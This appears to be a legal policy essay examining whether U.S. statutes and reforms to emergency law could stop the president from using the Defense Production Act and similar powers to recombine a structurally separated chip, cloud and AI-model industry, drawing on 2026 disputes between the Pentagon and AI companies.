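# Can statutes stop emergency powers from recombining a separated AI industry?

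## What separation would do, and how an emergency could undo it

Structural separation is a legal rule that bars one company from owning businesses at two or more specified stages of an industry. Congress imposed it on railroads and banks during the twentieth century. Scholars and advocacy groups now propose it for artificial intelligence, where a handful of corporations run the data centers, build or finance the models, and in some cases design the chips. A separation law would restrict ownership, but it would not by itself limit what the president may order the separated companies to do. American statutes give the president many emergency powers, which become usable once a stated condition is met, such as a declared emergency or a defense need. With these powers, a president could direct several separate companies much as a single owner would.

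No United States law requires the separation of the AI industry today, so nobody has tested whether Congress could write limits that stop emergency powers from recombining a separated industry. The evidence is indirect and comes from existing emergency statutes, how presidents have used them, and the government's disputes with AI companies in 2026.

### The AI stack and the reasons to divide it

People in industry and government often describe AI production as a stack, in which each layer depends on the ones beneath it. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, counts four layers, from bottom to top: chips, cloud, models and applications. Cloud companies install specialized chips in data centers and rent out the computing power. Developers use that power to train and run AI models, and other businesses build applications on the models. Proposals for separation mostly concern the lower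 three layers. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

A few companies dominate each layer of the AI industry. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) names Nvidia, TSMC and ASML among the leaders in chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the cloud. According to Ramzanali, those three cloud companies have two-thirds of the cloud market and operate about six in ten of the world's AI data centers. Their parent corporations also supply, buy from, compete with and invest in their cloud customers. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, also find concentration within and across the layers. In the dot-com boom, by contrast, internet start-ups and the telecommunications companies that carried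 their traffic were in separate sectors, though both were betting on the same growth, as Ramzanali (2025) points out in an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*.

A separation law would restore that distance. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* offers several versions: keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which others build), make the big technology firms sell their cloud businesses, or stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. Ramzanali would separate basic cloud services from the products that depend on them, including AI models. He suggests forbidding the separated companies to share staff or board members, so that information does not leak between them. His rules would not apply to a company that builds data centers only for its own use, as Meta does. A three-way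 separation of chips, cloud and models would have to go further than his proposal.

Separation has plenty of precedent in other industries. A 1906 act separated railroads from coal mines, and a 1933 act separated banks from the securities business. Congress has not passed a similar law for digital markets, though members have introduced bills such as the Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021.

Ramzanali takes his reasons for separation from Lina Khan, the legal scholar who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission. Khan gives six: to remove conflicts of interest, to stop a dominant firm from financing its way into the next market, to keep the system resilient, to promote diversity, to prevent excessive concentration of power, and to make the rules easy to administer. An emergency bears most directly on concentration of power. If a president can command all three layers, one person controls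 every stage of AI production, even if the layers have separate owners. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats corporate and state concentration as two paths to similar outcomes, with less agency for individuals in both. That comparison is loose, since a president answers to voters, courts and Congress in ways that a chief executive does not, but the difference matters only if those checks work during the emergency.

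### Three firms and four routes back together

Suppose the law has separated the AI industry into a chip designer, a cloud operator and a model developer, and none owns a share in another. The designer decides which customers get its scarce chips, the operator decides whose jobs run in its data centers, and the developer decides who may use its model and who may hold the weights. A merger would give one owner the right to make all these decisions together, and anyone else who can do so has most of what a merger would bring. Recombination here means bringing separately owned AI firms under one direction, or pooling their assets, whether or not ownership changes.

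The simplest way for the government to recombine the separated firms is to give each one its own order. The chip designer must fill a government purchase before its commercial ones, the cloud operator must set aside capacity for a federal project, and the developer must work on that project. Only the government holds the plan that connects these orders. The leading statute is the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government might use the DPA to compel contracts and to control the supply of computing power so tightly that nobody outside a government project could train the most advanced models. The effect would be close to nationalization, even though the firms would keep their owners. The paper adds that whether this is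 feasible is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Pooling moves the assets themselves. The government might have the developer place a copy of its weights with the cloud operator or in a federal laboratory, or have all three firms put their data in a common store. It could do this by command or through a voluntary agreement under the DPA, a government-sponsored arrangement that gives cooperating competitors a defense against antitrust claims. Pooling is probably the hardest of the four routes to reverse. When an order for computing time ends, the machines go back to other customers, but copied weights remain until somebody deletes every copy, and the developer has no easy way to check that this has been done.

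A government can also gain influence over companies by buying stakes in them. In August 2025 the United States acquired 433 million shares of the chipmaker Intel, a 9.9 percent stake that made it the largest single shareholder. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that much of the $8.9 billion price came from grants Intel was already due to receive. By November 2026 the government held stakes in 40 companies. The Pentagon never stated a legal basis for the stakes it took in its suppliers, and the likely justifications are weak, according to *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026).

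The government may next take stakes in model developers. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) described a White House plan in June to give Americans equity in such firms, though no legal mechanism for it existed. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a 5 percent stake in each leading AI company. A stake that size would not give the government control of a company, but a government with shares in the designer, the operator and the developer would be a common owner across the stack, and a separation law written with private conglomerates in mind might not cover it. Outright nationalization would go further, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists it alongside public-private partnerships and a government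 project built from scratch.

Officials can also pressure companies without issuing a formal order. An official might telephone the cloud operator and mention its federal contracts, or tell the developer that an order will follow if it does not cooperate. In November 2026 defense officials reportedly weighed using the DPA to reinstate Jensen Huang at Nvidia, although the Act gives the president no say over a private company's personnel, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* notes. Officials can threaten more than they have the legal power to do, and if the company gives way, there is no order for a court to examine.

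### The parts of an emergency power

Many of these powers remain unused in statute until a president activates them. The powers include seizing property, controlling the means of production and regulating private enterprise (Congressional Research Service, 2001). Each power has four parts, and Congress can draft each part tightly or loosely.

The trigger is the condition that makes a power available, together with the person who decides whether that condition is met. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* explains that under the National Emergencies Act (NEA), the 1976 law on how national emergencies begin, continue and end, the president must formally declare an emergency and specify which statutes the declaration activates. A guide from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, listed 136 powers available in national emergencies as of September 2019, including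 13 available only when Congress declares the emergency. Some other powers don't require a declared emergency. For example, the president can put government orders first under the DPA based on a finding about national defense needs.

The next consideration is which actions the statute allows. A power to move a government order to the front of the queue differs from a power to take property or to make one company give its data to another. The effect on the three firms depends heavily on how general the wording is.

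Limits are the conditions that apply while the power is in use, such as a spending cap or a duty to notify Congress. Congress might most want notice during an emergency, but the president can waive some notice requirements then. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must tell the responsible committees in writing before guaranteeing DPA loans that total more than $50 million, but may waive that duty during a declared national emergency.

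Finally, emergency powers end in different ways. A national emergency lapses after one year unless the president renews it, according to the *Fact Sheet* on the NEA from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Other powers have a sunset clause, under which they expire on a set date unless Congress renews them. In August 2026, most of the DPA's authorities were set to expire on September 30, but EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports a new invocation of the Act on October 22.

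### The five guardrails

A guardrail is a statutory limit on when, how, for how long or for what purpose the president may use an emergency power. Five kinds are relevant to recombination, and they limit different parts of the power.

| Guardrail | Part it acts on | What it would mean for the three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The end | The power to direct the firms lapses on a fixed day unless Congress renews it |
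| Approval by Congress | The trigger, and any renewal | The president needs a vote to begin, or to go on beyond a short first period |
| Court review | The trigger and the action, by enforcing the terms of both | A firm can ask a judge whether the emergency finding is sound and whether the order fits the statute |
| Disclosure duties | The limits during use | The president must report which firms received orders, and why |
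| Ban on forced sharing | The action | The president may demand chips or computing time, but no transfer of data or weights |

The Project On Government Oversight wants a declared emergency to end after 30 days unless Congress votes to extend it, and to need a new vote every year after that. At present, the president can keep an emergency going by renewing it if Congress does nothing.

The effectiveness of court review depends heavily on the rest of the statute. The Congressional Research Service (2004) observed that courts can hear disputes over the legality of emergency actions, but judges apply the standard that Congress wrote. If the trigger is the president's own opinion that defense requires something, a judge has little basis for reviewing it. Disclosure also matters, because courts and committees can do little about orders they don't know about.

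The ban on forced sharing differs somewhat from the other limits because it rules out one action altogether. Even with a genuine emergency, a favorable vote and a full report to Congress, a president could not use the power in question to demand the developer's weights.

All five guardrails apply only to formal emergency powers, so two of the four routes fall partly or wholly outside them. A government that acquires shares through an ordinary spending program might never use the statute that contains the guardrails, and the same is true of an official who secures compliance with a telephone call.

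### Why it matters that these are ordinary laws

A separation rule and its guardrails would be acts of Congress, with the same rank as any other. When two federal statutes conflict and no reasonable reading reconciles them, courts generally prefer the later to the earlier and the specific to the general. If Congress separates the industry in 2027 and then, after an attack in 2030, authorizes the president to put the designer, the operator and the developer under one manager despite any other law, the 2030 act prevails even if the 2027 act is never repealed. An older emergency power may also survive the separation law. If that power is specific and the separation law does not mention emergencies, a judge may conclude that Congress meant to leave the power as it was. Congress can address this by naming the existing powers that the separation law overrides, but only the Constitution can prevent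 a later Congress from overriding the separation law itself.

Congress reconsiders limits it has set. As the DPA stood in August 2026, certain purchases and subsidies above $50 million required an act of Congress. H.R. 7688, a bill to extend and revise the law, would drop that requirement. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill in April by 41 votes to 0. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would also tighten other limits. It would end the president's power to waive notice of large loans and loan guarantees, and would restrict priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

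## How existing law could direct separately owned AI firms

A president who wanted the chip designer, the cloud operator and the model developer to work as one would find most of the necessary powers in the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts seven authorities in the original Act. In 1953 Congress renewed three of them and let the other four expire, including Title II, which had let the government requisition property. The others covered prices and wages, labor disputes, and consumer and real estate loans. The DPA therefore doesn't let a president take a data center or model weights outright. The surviving titles let the president give companies orders (Title I), finance them (Title III) and demand information from them (Title VII, which also covers voluntary agreements).

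Congress has since postponed the September 30 expiry date to December 11. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains the new date, and GovCon Wire reported in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* that the stopgap funding act became law in September.

Each title depends on a link to "national defense", which the Act defines broadly. The Congressional Research Service lists military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and the protection of critical infrastructure among the activities the definition covers. AI is not on the list, but officials could easily link national defense to a model that plans military logistics or finds flaws in power grid software.

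### Title I: priority, acceptance and allocation

The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* (50 U.S.C. 4511) contains three powers that differ a good deal in reach.

Under the priority power, the president can require a company to perform a contract ahead of any other if the president "deems" it necessary or appropriate for national defense. Officials do this by rating the order. The Pentagon uses two ratings, DO and DX, according to NDIA, a defense industry association. A DO order goes ahead of ordinary commercial work, and a DX order goes ahead of both. Several departments run this system for different goods, and under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Commerce Department covers everything not assigned elsewhere. That presumably includes chips, computing time and AI models. Commerce has authorized the Pentagon to rate its own contracts for industrial resources.

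The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) generally requires a company to accept a rated order, even if it conflicts with commercial work. The company may not charge the government more than it charges comparable customers. The 2019 rules allow 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, but an emergency preparedness order can shorten this to 12 hours if a hazard is imminent, or six hours if one has already occurred. The company must also pass the rating on to suppliers whose goods it needs to fill the order. A rated order to a cloud operator can therefore lead to a rated order to a chip designer, even if the two have different owners.

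The president can require any person found "capable" of performing a defense contract to accept it, including a company that does not want the government as a customer. This power does not cover employment contracts, so the government could order the company to do a job but could not use the power to make its engineers stay.

Allocation reaches further than either of these, because it lets the president decide how materials, services and facilities are shared among everyone. Officials could use it to ration the designer's chips among all the country's cloud companies, or to tell the operator which developers may train models this year. The government used it in the Korean War to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production, and in the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).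 Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that the government had barely used the power since the Korean War.

Title I requires modest findings. To compel a company to accept orders and give them priority, the president need only judge that the orders serve national defense and that the company can do the work. The Act requires more before the president can control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. The text requires these findings only for control of the civilian market, although the Congressional Research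 Service describes them as a condition for any use of Title I. The provision also mentions only "material". Congress added services to the allocation power in 1991 but not to this provision, so a president rationing cloud computing might argue that the findings are unnecessary. That argument is open to challenge, because the Act's definition of materials includes some services ancillary to their use.

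Presidents can also make the findings quickly. In March 2020, President Trump made them for health and medical resources in one sentence of Executive Order 13909 and let the health secretary add items later. An order about AI chips could follow the same form.

Congress told agencies to write rules for using these powers "under both emergency and nonemergency conditions", so the president can use them without a declared emergency unless H.R. 7688 becomes law. In the same subsection, Congress told agencies to consult one another, where practicable, on a "consistent and unified" federal system of priorities and allocations, so the system is designed for coordination across departments and industries.

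SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), a chip foundry's notice about the rated-order system, lists the penalties. A willful violation can bring a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both under the DPA, and up to $50,000 and three years under the Selective Service Act and related statutes. The fines are trivial for a large AI company, but the prison terms are significant. The government can also seek an injunction making a supplier stop all other work until it has filled the rated orders.

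The reported discussions about Nvidia show how officials might use that kind of disruption. An unnamed official reportedly said the Act could make the company shift more of its production to military projects, which would cut into its profits. The Pentagon said the discussions never took place, according to *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (2026). Title I can indeed reorder a chip designer's work. It gives officials less control over manufacturing, because a rated order binds Nvidia but not a factory in Taiwan that makes its chips.

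### Whether a company must supply what it does not make

Commerce's rules let a supplier reject a rated order on some grounds, unless the department directs otherwise. The supplier may refuse an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed" (15 C.F.R. 700.13(c)), or turn away a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. It may also refuse to supply something it produces only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, which could matter to a developer that keeps its strongest model for internal work.

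These grounds would not protect the developer for long against a determined administration, because Commerce can override them. They also vary by department. The Transportation Department's parallel rule in the Code of Federal Regulations lets a company refuse a service "not capable of being performed". A company that could do the work but chooses not to offer it would probably have no ground for refusal under that wording, though it would under Commerce's. Transportation's rule protects companies better in another respect, because it requires them to reject an order if federal law prohibits them from meeting its terms. The 2019 edition of Commerce's rule contains no such requirement. A separation law that banned forced transfers of weights would be safer if the statute itself gave companies a right of refusal.

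The regulation also leaves open whether the Act lets the government make a company accept a contract for a product it does not ordinarily supply. Baker reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security take the view that it does. He disagrees, writing that if Congress had meant to give such a power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", and it is not. Rozenshtein adds that the major questions doctrine supports Baker. Under that doctrine, which he says the Supreme Court used in its recent tariff ruling, judges are skeptical when an agency finds a vast power in ambiguous words. He also thinks the doctrine has limits here, because Congress plainly did mean the Act to allow some compulsion. In his view, the government's case weakens as its demands move away from priority access to existing products.

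Each side can find support in section 4511. The government would point to the word "capable", since a company can be capable of making something it has never sold. A company would point to the phrase "assuring such priority", which states the purpose of compelled acceptance. Priority suggests that customers are already waiting for a product, which would not be the case if the product did not exist. This argument supports Baker's reading when a company would have to design something new, but it is much weaker when the company already has the product and objects only to the customer's terms.

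### Three demands

Rozenshtein was writing about a threat that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made on February 24, 2026, to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Hegseth told the company he would invoke the Defense Production Act unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A Pentagon memorandum in January had directed that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use."

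Priority computing time is the easiest demand for the government to defend, because the cloud operator already rents out computing power and the order only moves the government ahead of other customers. Officials regularly use the priority power to buy software and IT services, and Rozenshtein treats it as well established. The same reasoning covers early delivery of chips, or faster access to the model the developer sells to everyone.

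These orders could pose a problem for a separation law because Section 4511 does not limit how much of a company's capacity they may take. Officials would rely on the same statutory language to order a tenth of the operator's machines or nine-tenths, although the larger order would leave other developers with almost nothing to train on. At some point officials would arguably be controlling the civilian market and would need the scarcity findings. Funding would also limit the orders, since the government has to pay for the machines and Congress has to appropriate the money.

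A demand for the model without its usage restrictions is harder to judge. The government would say it wants the same product, with the same weights and capabilities, under a different contract. The developer would answer that the restrictions are part of what it sells and that it offers no one an unrestricted version. If the government relied on priority, the developer could invoke its right to regular terms of sale, at least until Commerce directed otherwise. The government might do better with allocation, because the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he or she thinks necessary. Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the DPA applies to AI, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein believes the broad allocation language arguably favors the government. That seems right on the wording alone, but a judge could read "conditions" as covering only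 who receives a service and when, which would leave the developer's restrictions in place.

Retraining the model to remove its safety restrictions looks much more like making a new product. The government's one textual argument is that the DPA's definition of services includes the development of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein doubts that courts would accept it. He compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that Congress had chosen not to confer the authority the government wanted. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in courts' powers. The DPA would give the government a stronger legal basis because it expressly allows compulsion.

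The developer might also have a constitutional defense against an order to retrain its model. If training choices are editorial decisions, forcing a company to change them could violate the First Amendment by making it express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

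Title I authority is therefore strongest over chips and computing time, which most resemble the industrial goods Congress had in mind in 1950, and weakest over changes to the model. This weakness would protect the developer's model but perhaps not its market position, because a government with enough computing time could train its own model or have a more cooperative developer train one.

### Title III: loans, purchases and shares

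Under Title III the government can help companies expand production it considers essential to national defense by lending money, guaranteeing private loans, buying products, promising to buy them later, or paying subsidies. It could, for example, commit to buying the designer's next chip, lend the operator money for a new data center, and subsidize the developer. Each company can decline the money, but if all three accept, one government becomes an important customer or lender at every stage.

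The administration has recently used Title III mostly for energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) traces the money to a $1 billion appropriation in the 2025 budget law, which gave no further instructions for spending it. The Energy Department has assigned $42 million to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million to upgrades at 13 coal-fired power plants. President Trump supported such spending with written determinations. One named transformers and transmission lines as essential to national defense, and a similar determination for data centers would need few changes.

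The sums may soon become much larger. Congress put $952 million into the DPA's Title III fund over the ten fiscal years to 2019, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for the DPA for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The president can use Title III without a declared emergency, but declaring one makes it easier. Ordinarily, purchases and subsidies above $50 million require an act of Congress, and the president must determine that certain conditions exist and notify Congress of the industrial shortfall. Much of this does not apply during a national emergency, or if the president finds that acting is necessary to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense. In March 2020, President Trump waived requirements of this kind for the length of the coronavirus emergency, and he did so again in each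 of his energy determinations in April 2026. President Biden used the waiver in February 2023.

It is doubtful whether Title III allows the government to buy shares. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company, which put the department in line to become the company's largest shareholder. The company's filings cite section 303, the part of Title III on purchases and subsidies. The Congressional Research Service points out that this section does not explicitly authorize equity investments.

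H.R. 7688 would let the government take equity stakes in companies under the DPA, but not reach a stake of 15 percent or more. The government would also have to seek to sell its shares as soon as commercially feasible. Because the 15 percent limit would apply to each company separately, the government could own 14 percent each of the designer, the operator and the developer. Williams (2026) reports in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate defense panel proposed its own restrictions on the Pentagon's equity deals in June, including an oversight board and briefings.

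### Title VII: the power to demand information

Title VII lets the president collect any information the president considers "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act. A person who refuses can be fined up to $10,000. The government must keep most of this information confidential.

President Biden applied this power to AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Section 4.2 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than the largest models of the time had used. Developers had to report their training activities, the results of red-team tests (in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously), who held the model weights, and how the weights were protected. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak,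 2024) described the start of the safety reports in January 2024. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

Reports like these would show a planner which firms hold the computing power and which models they are training. A president would need to know both before issuing orders under Title I, but the reports alone do not put a company under anyone's direction. Rozenshtein also sees them as a precedent that makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all. But he calls going from requiring reports to compelling companies under Title I an enormous escalation.

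Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, take a narrower view of Title VII. They were examining a White House idea to have developers give the government first access to powerful models. They describe the title as a "potpourri" of provisions that help administer the Act, with an information power meant for inspecting a company's books, records and properties to find weak points in supply chains. They conclude that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly anywhere in the DPA. This is compatible with much of what Rozenshtein says. Biden asked developers for facts about their weights but left the weights with the companies, so his order offers little support for a demand to hand over a model.

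### What IEEPA and section 706 add

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law, lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. A president could use the law to stop the operator from renting computing power to a foreign customer, or to freeze a foreign investor's stake in the developer. The law gives no general authority over business among three American firms, and it is a poor basis for ordering any of them to produce something.

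Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to the DPA's lapsed requisition power. After proclaiming a war or a threat of war, the president may close facilities for wire communication or have a federal department use and control them, with compensation for the owners. For radio stations and similar devices, proclaiming another kind of national emergency is enough. The cloud operator's network links would be the obvious target. A data center less clearly counts as a facility for wire communication, because carrying messages is incidental to its main business of computing. Even under a broad reading, the government could take control of the building and its equipment but would have no express power to make the developer train a model there.

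Ball and Frazier argue that neither law supports the review system they examined, because subjecting American companies to it would require stretched interpretations that courts would probably not accept. The same objection would apply to using either law to run the whole stack.

The table shows how far each power reaches. Only IEEPA and section 706 depend on a formal declaration or proclamation.

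| Power | Chip designer | Cloud operator | Model developer | Declared emergency needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA Title I: priority | Government chip orders first | Government computing jobs first | Faster access to the existing model | No |
| DPA Title I: compelled acceptance | Existing chips; new designs disputed | Existing services; new ones disputed | Existing model; retraining doubtful | No |
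| DPA Title I: allocation | Rationing of chips among customers | Rationing of computing time | Access without usage restrictions disputed | No, but control of the civilian market requires scarcity findings |
| DPA Title III: finance | Loans, purchases, subsidies; shares disputed | Same | Same | No, but an emergency lets the president waive conditions |
| DPA Title VII: information | Reports on production and supply | Reports on computing clusters | Reports on training and tests; handover of the model doubtful | No |
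| IEEPA | Foreign sales and investors | Foreign customers and investors | Foreign customers and investors | Yes |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Little or no reach | Network links; data centers uncertain | Little or no reach | Yes: war or threat of war for wire facilities, or another proclaimed emergency for radio |

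## The view that well-designed statutes can hold

Reformers of American emergency law argue that Congress can restrain emergency powers but has so far written the limits badly. Their main example is the National Emergencies Act (NEA), which they say failed because Congress had to act to end an emergency, the president could decide what counted as one, and nobody was penalized for ignoring the rules. They see these as drafting faults that a better statute could correct. If they are right, a law that separates chips, cloud and models could contain limits that last through an emergency.

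### How the 1976 law failed

In the early 1970s, Senator Charles Mathias discovered that President Truman's 1950 emergency declaration for the Korean War was still in force, and that the government was relying on it to fight in Vietnam. Goitein (2024), who directs the Brennan Center's national security program, told a Senate committee how this discovery led to the National Emergencies Act (NEA). Its strongest safeguard let the House and Senate end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature.

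In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress could not overrule the executive with a resolution that the president could not veto. Congress then switched to ending emergencies by joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so if every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can keep an emergency going.

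The border wall emergency of 2019 shows how much the change mattered. Both chambers voted to end it, the Senate by 59 to 41, and President Trump vetoed the resolution. Under the 1976 rule, the same votes would have ended the emergency, as Dayton (2023) told a House subcommittee on behalf of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, in *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system*. This is good evidence that the wording of a limit can decide the outcome. But even an easy veto does little if legislators don't use it, and Congress never held a vote under the original rule, which lasted until 1983. The Act also required Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency. By Goitein's count that should have produced more than 90 meetings, yet before 2019 members had introduced only one resolution to end an emergency.

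The NEA also did not define an emergency. An early draft described when a president could declare one, but a Senate committee removed the description because it seemed too broad. The committee left the definition to the individual statutes that grant emergency powers, and most of them have none. The Brennan Center now counts 137 such powers. Ninety-nine require only the president's signature on a declaration, 13 add a trivial condition, and 25 add a substantial one. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) gives the example of the emergency waiver in Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA). The waiver's only legal test is whether a declared emergency exists, so a court arguably has no standard to apply.

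Finally, presidents faced no penalty for ignoring the Act. The Act requires a report to Congress on emergency spending every six months. According to Goitein, the executive branch appears to have stopped sending these reports more than twenty years ago, except for emergencies that rely only on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and no president lost a power as a result. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026) similarly argues that a president has little to lose by claiming a power that judges later reject, because emergency declarations take effect at once and courts move slowly.

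For decades these faults did limited damage because presidents held back. Nearly 70 percent of the powers had never been used when the Brennan Center reviewed them. Healy (2024) compared the powers to weapons in a vault left open for decades, with only the president's self-restraint remaining as a check. That restraint has since weakened. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counted nine new national emergencies in the first eight months of Trump's second term, against 11 in all four years of Biden's presidency.

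### Making emergencies end by default

The reformers' main remedy is to have a declared emergency end after about 30 days unless both chambers vote to continue it, with fast-track rules to guarantee a vote. Dayton traces the idea to the aftermath of *Chadha*, when Joe Biden, then a senator, argued for automatic expiry and Stephen Breyer, then a judge, suggested a fast track for laws confirming executive action. The ARTICLE ONE Act is the best-known current version.

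Under this change, a president who now needs 34 senators to keep an emergency in force would need a majority in both chambers. Goitein reports that House leaders have blocked votes on ending Trump's emergencies, but blocking a vote under the new rule would end the emergency. She also doesn't want the official who declares an emergency to decide alone whether to prolong the extra powers it brings.

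Reformers would add limits on how a president may use emergency powers. Goitein supports provisions that would confine the president to powers related to the emergency, forbid using them for anything Congress has refused since the emergency began, and end every emergency after five years. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* recommends publishing the president's reports. It also recommends that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, review the existing powers so that Congress can decide which to revise or repeal.

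These changes to the NEA would not protect the three AI firms from the orders that matter most. The president can use Title I of the DPA without declaring an emergency, and the main reform bills exempt declarations that rely only on IEEPA. Congress would have to put similar limits into the DPA. The March version of H.R. 7688 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) takes a small step in that direction by limiting presidential control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year. The president could add up to 180 days by personally reporting to Congress that national defense requires it. The extension would not need a vote, so Congress would still have to act to stop it.

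### Precommitment and rising majorities

A legislature precommits when it sets rules in calm times because it expects to judge badly under pressure. Goitein compares emergency statutes to an advance medical directive, in which a patient says what doctors should do if the patient later cannot speak. Congress likewise decides beforehand what a president may do in a crisis that moves too fast for legislation. She adds that a doctor should not follow the directive when the patient is awake and asks for something else. By the same reasoning, a president should not use an old emergency power to do what Congress has just refused.

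Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, worries that Congress will act out of panic. After the September 11 attacks, Ackerman (2004) predicted in *The Emergency Constitution* a cycle in which politicians pass repressive laws and promise security, another attack comes, and the public demands harsher laws. In an essay for the Center for American Progress, he argues that elections speed up the cycle because candidates gain by calling their rivals soft on terrorism. He does not expect courts to stop it because he thinks they failed to protect basic rights in earlier panics. He would allow strong measures quickly but make them increasingly hard to prolong.

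The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was in session, or for two weeks at most if it had to assemble. After that, a growing share of legislators would have to vote to continue the emergency. The last two columns apply his percentages to a Congress in which every member votes.

| Period | Support required | Senators | Representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First one or two weeks | None | 0 | 0 |
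| Next two or three months | Majority | 51, or 50 and the vice president | 218 |
| Next two months | 60 percent | 60 | 261 |
| Next two months | 70 percent | 70 | 305 |
| Each two months after that | 80 percent | 80 | 348 |

After six to eight months, 21 senators could end the emergency by voting no. Ackerman thinks few modern societies could sustain 80 percent support unless attacks kept coming, so almost every emergency would end. He also expects presidents to use the powers more mildly in the meantime, because they will soon need the opposition's votes. Nervous legislators could vote yes in the first weeks, when a bare majority is enough, and later say they had supported the president but the danger had passed. After an emergency expired, the support needed for a new one would fall step by step on the same timetable, so the president could not immediately start again at 50 percent.

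Ackerman saw that needing the opposition's votes would also tempt the executive to hide its mistakes. He therefore proposed giving the opposition a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents. In the United States, the opposition would be the party that does not hold the presidency. The committees would report to their fellow legislators before each vote, in secret if necessary.

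He designed the scheme for terrorism and preventive detention, but some of it carries over to industry. A startup could probably survive two weeks without its usual computing time, though perhaps not a year. The scheme would do much less to protect model weights, because the government could demand a copy in the first week, before any legislator had voted.

Ackerman concedes that a constitutional amendment along these lines has no chance in the United States. He suggests putting much of the design in a framework statute, an ordinary law that sets procedures for later decisions. The rising majorities would lose much of their force in a statute. If 55 percent of each chamber voted to renew a power and the president signed the resolution, the renewal would be valid law even if an earlier statute required 60 percent. The higher thresholds could operate only as internal rules of the House and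 Senate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) acknowledges that either chamber can change such rules at any time.

Automatic expiry is less vulnerable to this problem. A later Congress could still extend the power, but only by passing a new law, which members would have to vote for in public.

### Narrowing or repealing the powers

Stricter critics would rather shrink the powers than add procedures for using them. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) describes the Act as a wartime measure that has become a general-purpose tool for presidents of both parties to subsidize favored industries. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the vague definition of "national defense" gives a president almost limitless opportunity to use the Act. It also points to the president's power to waive the spending limits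 in Title III.

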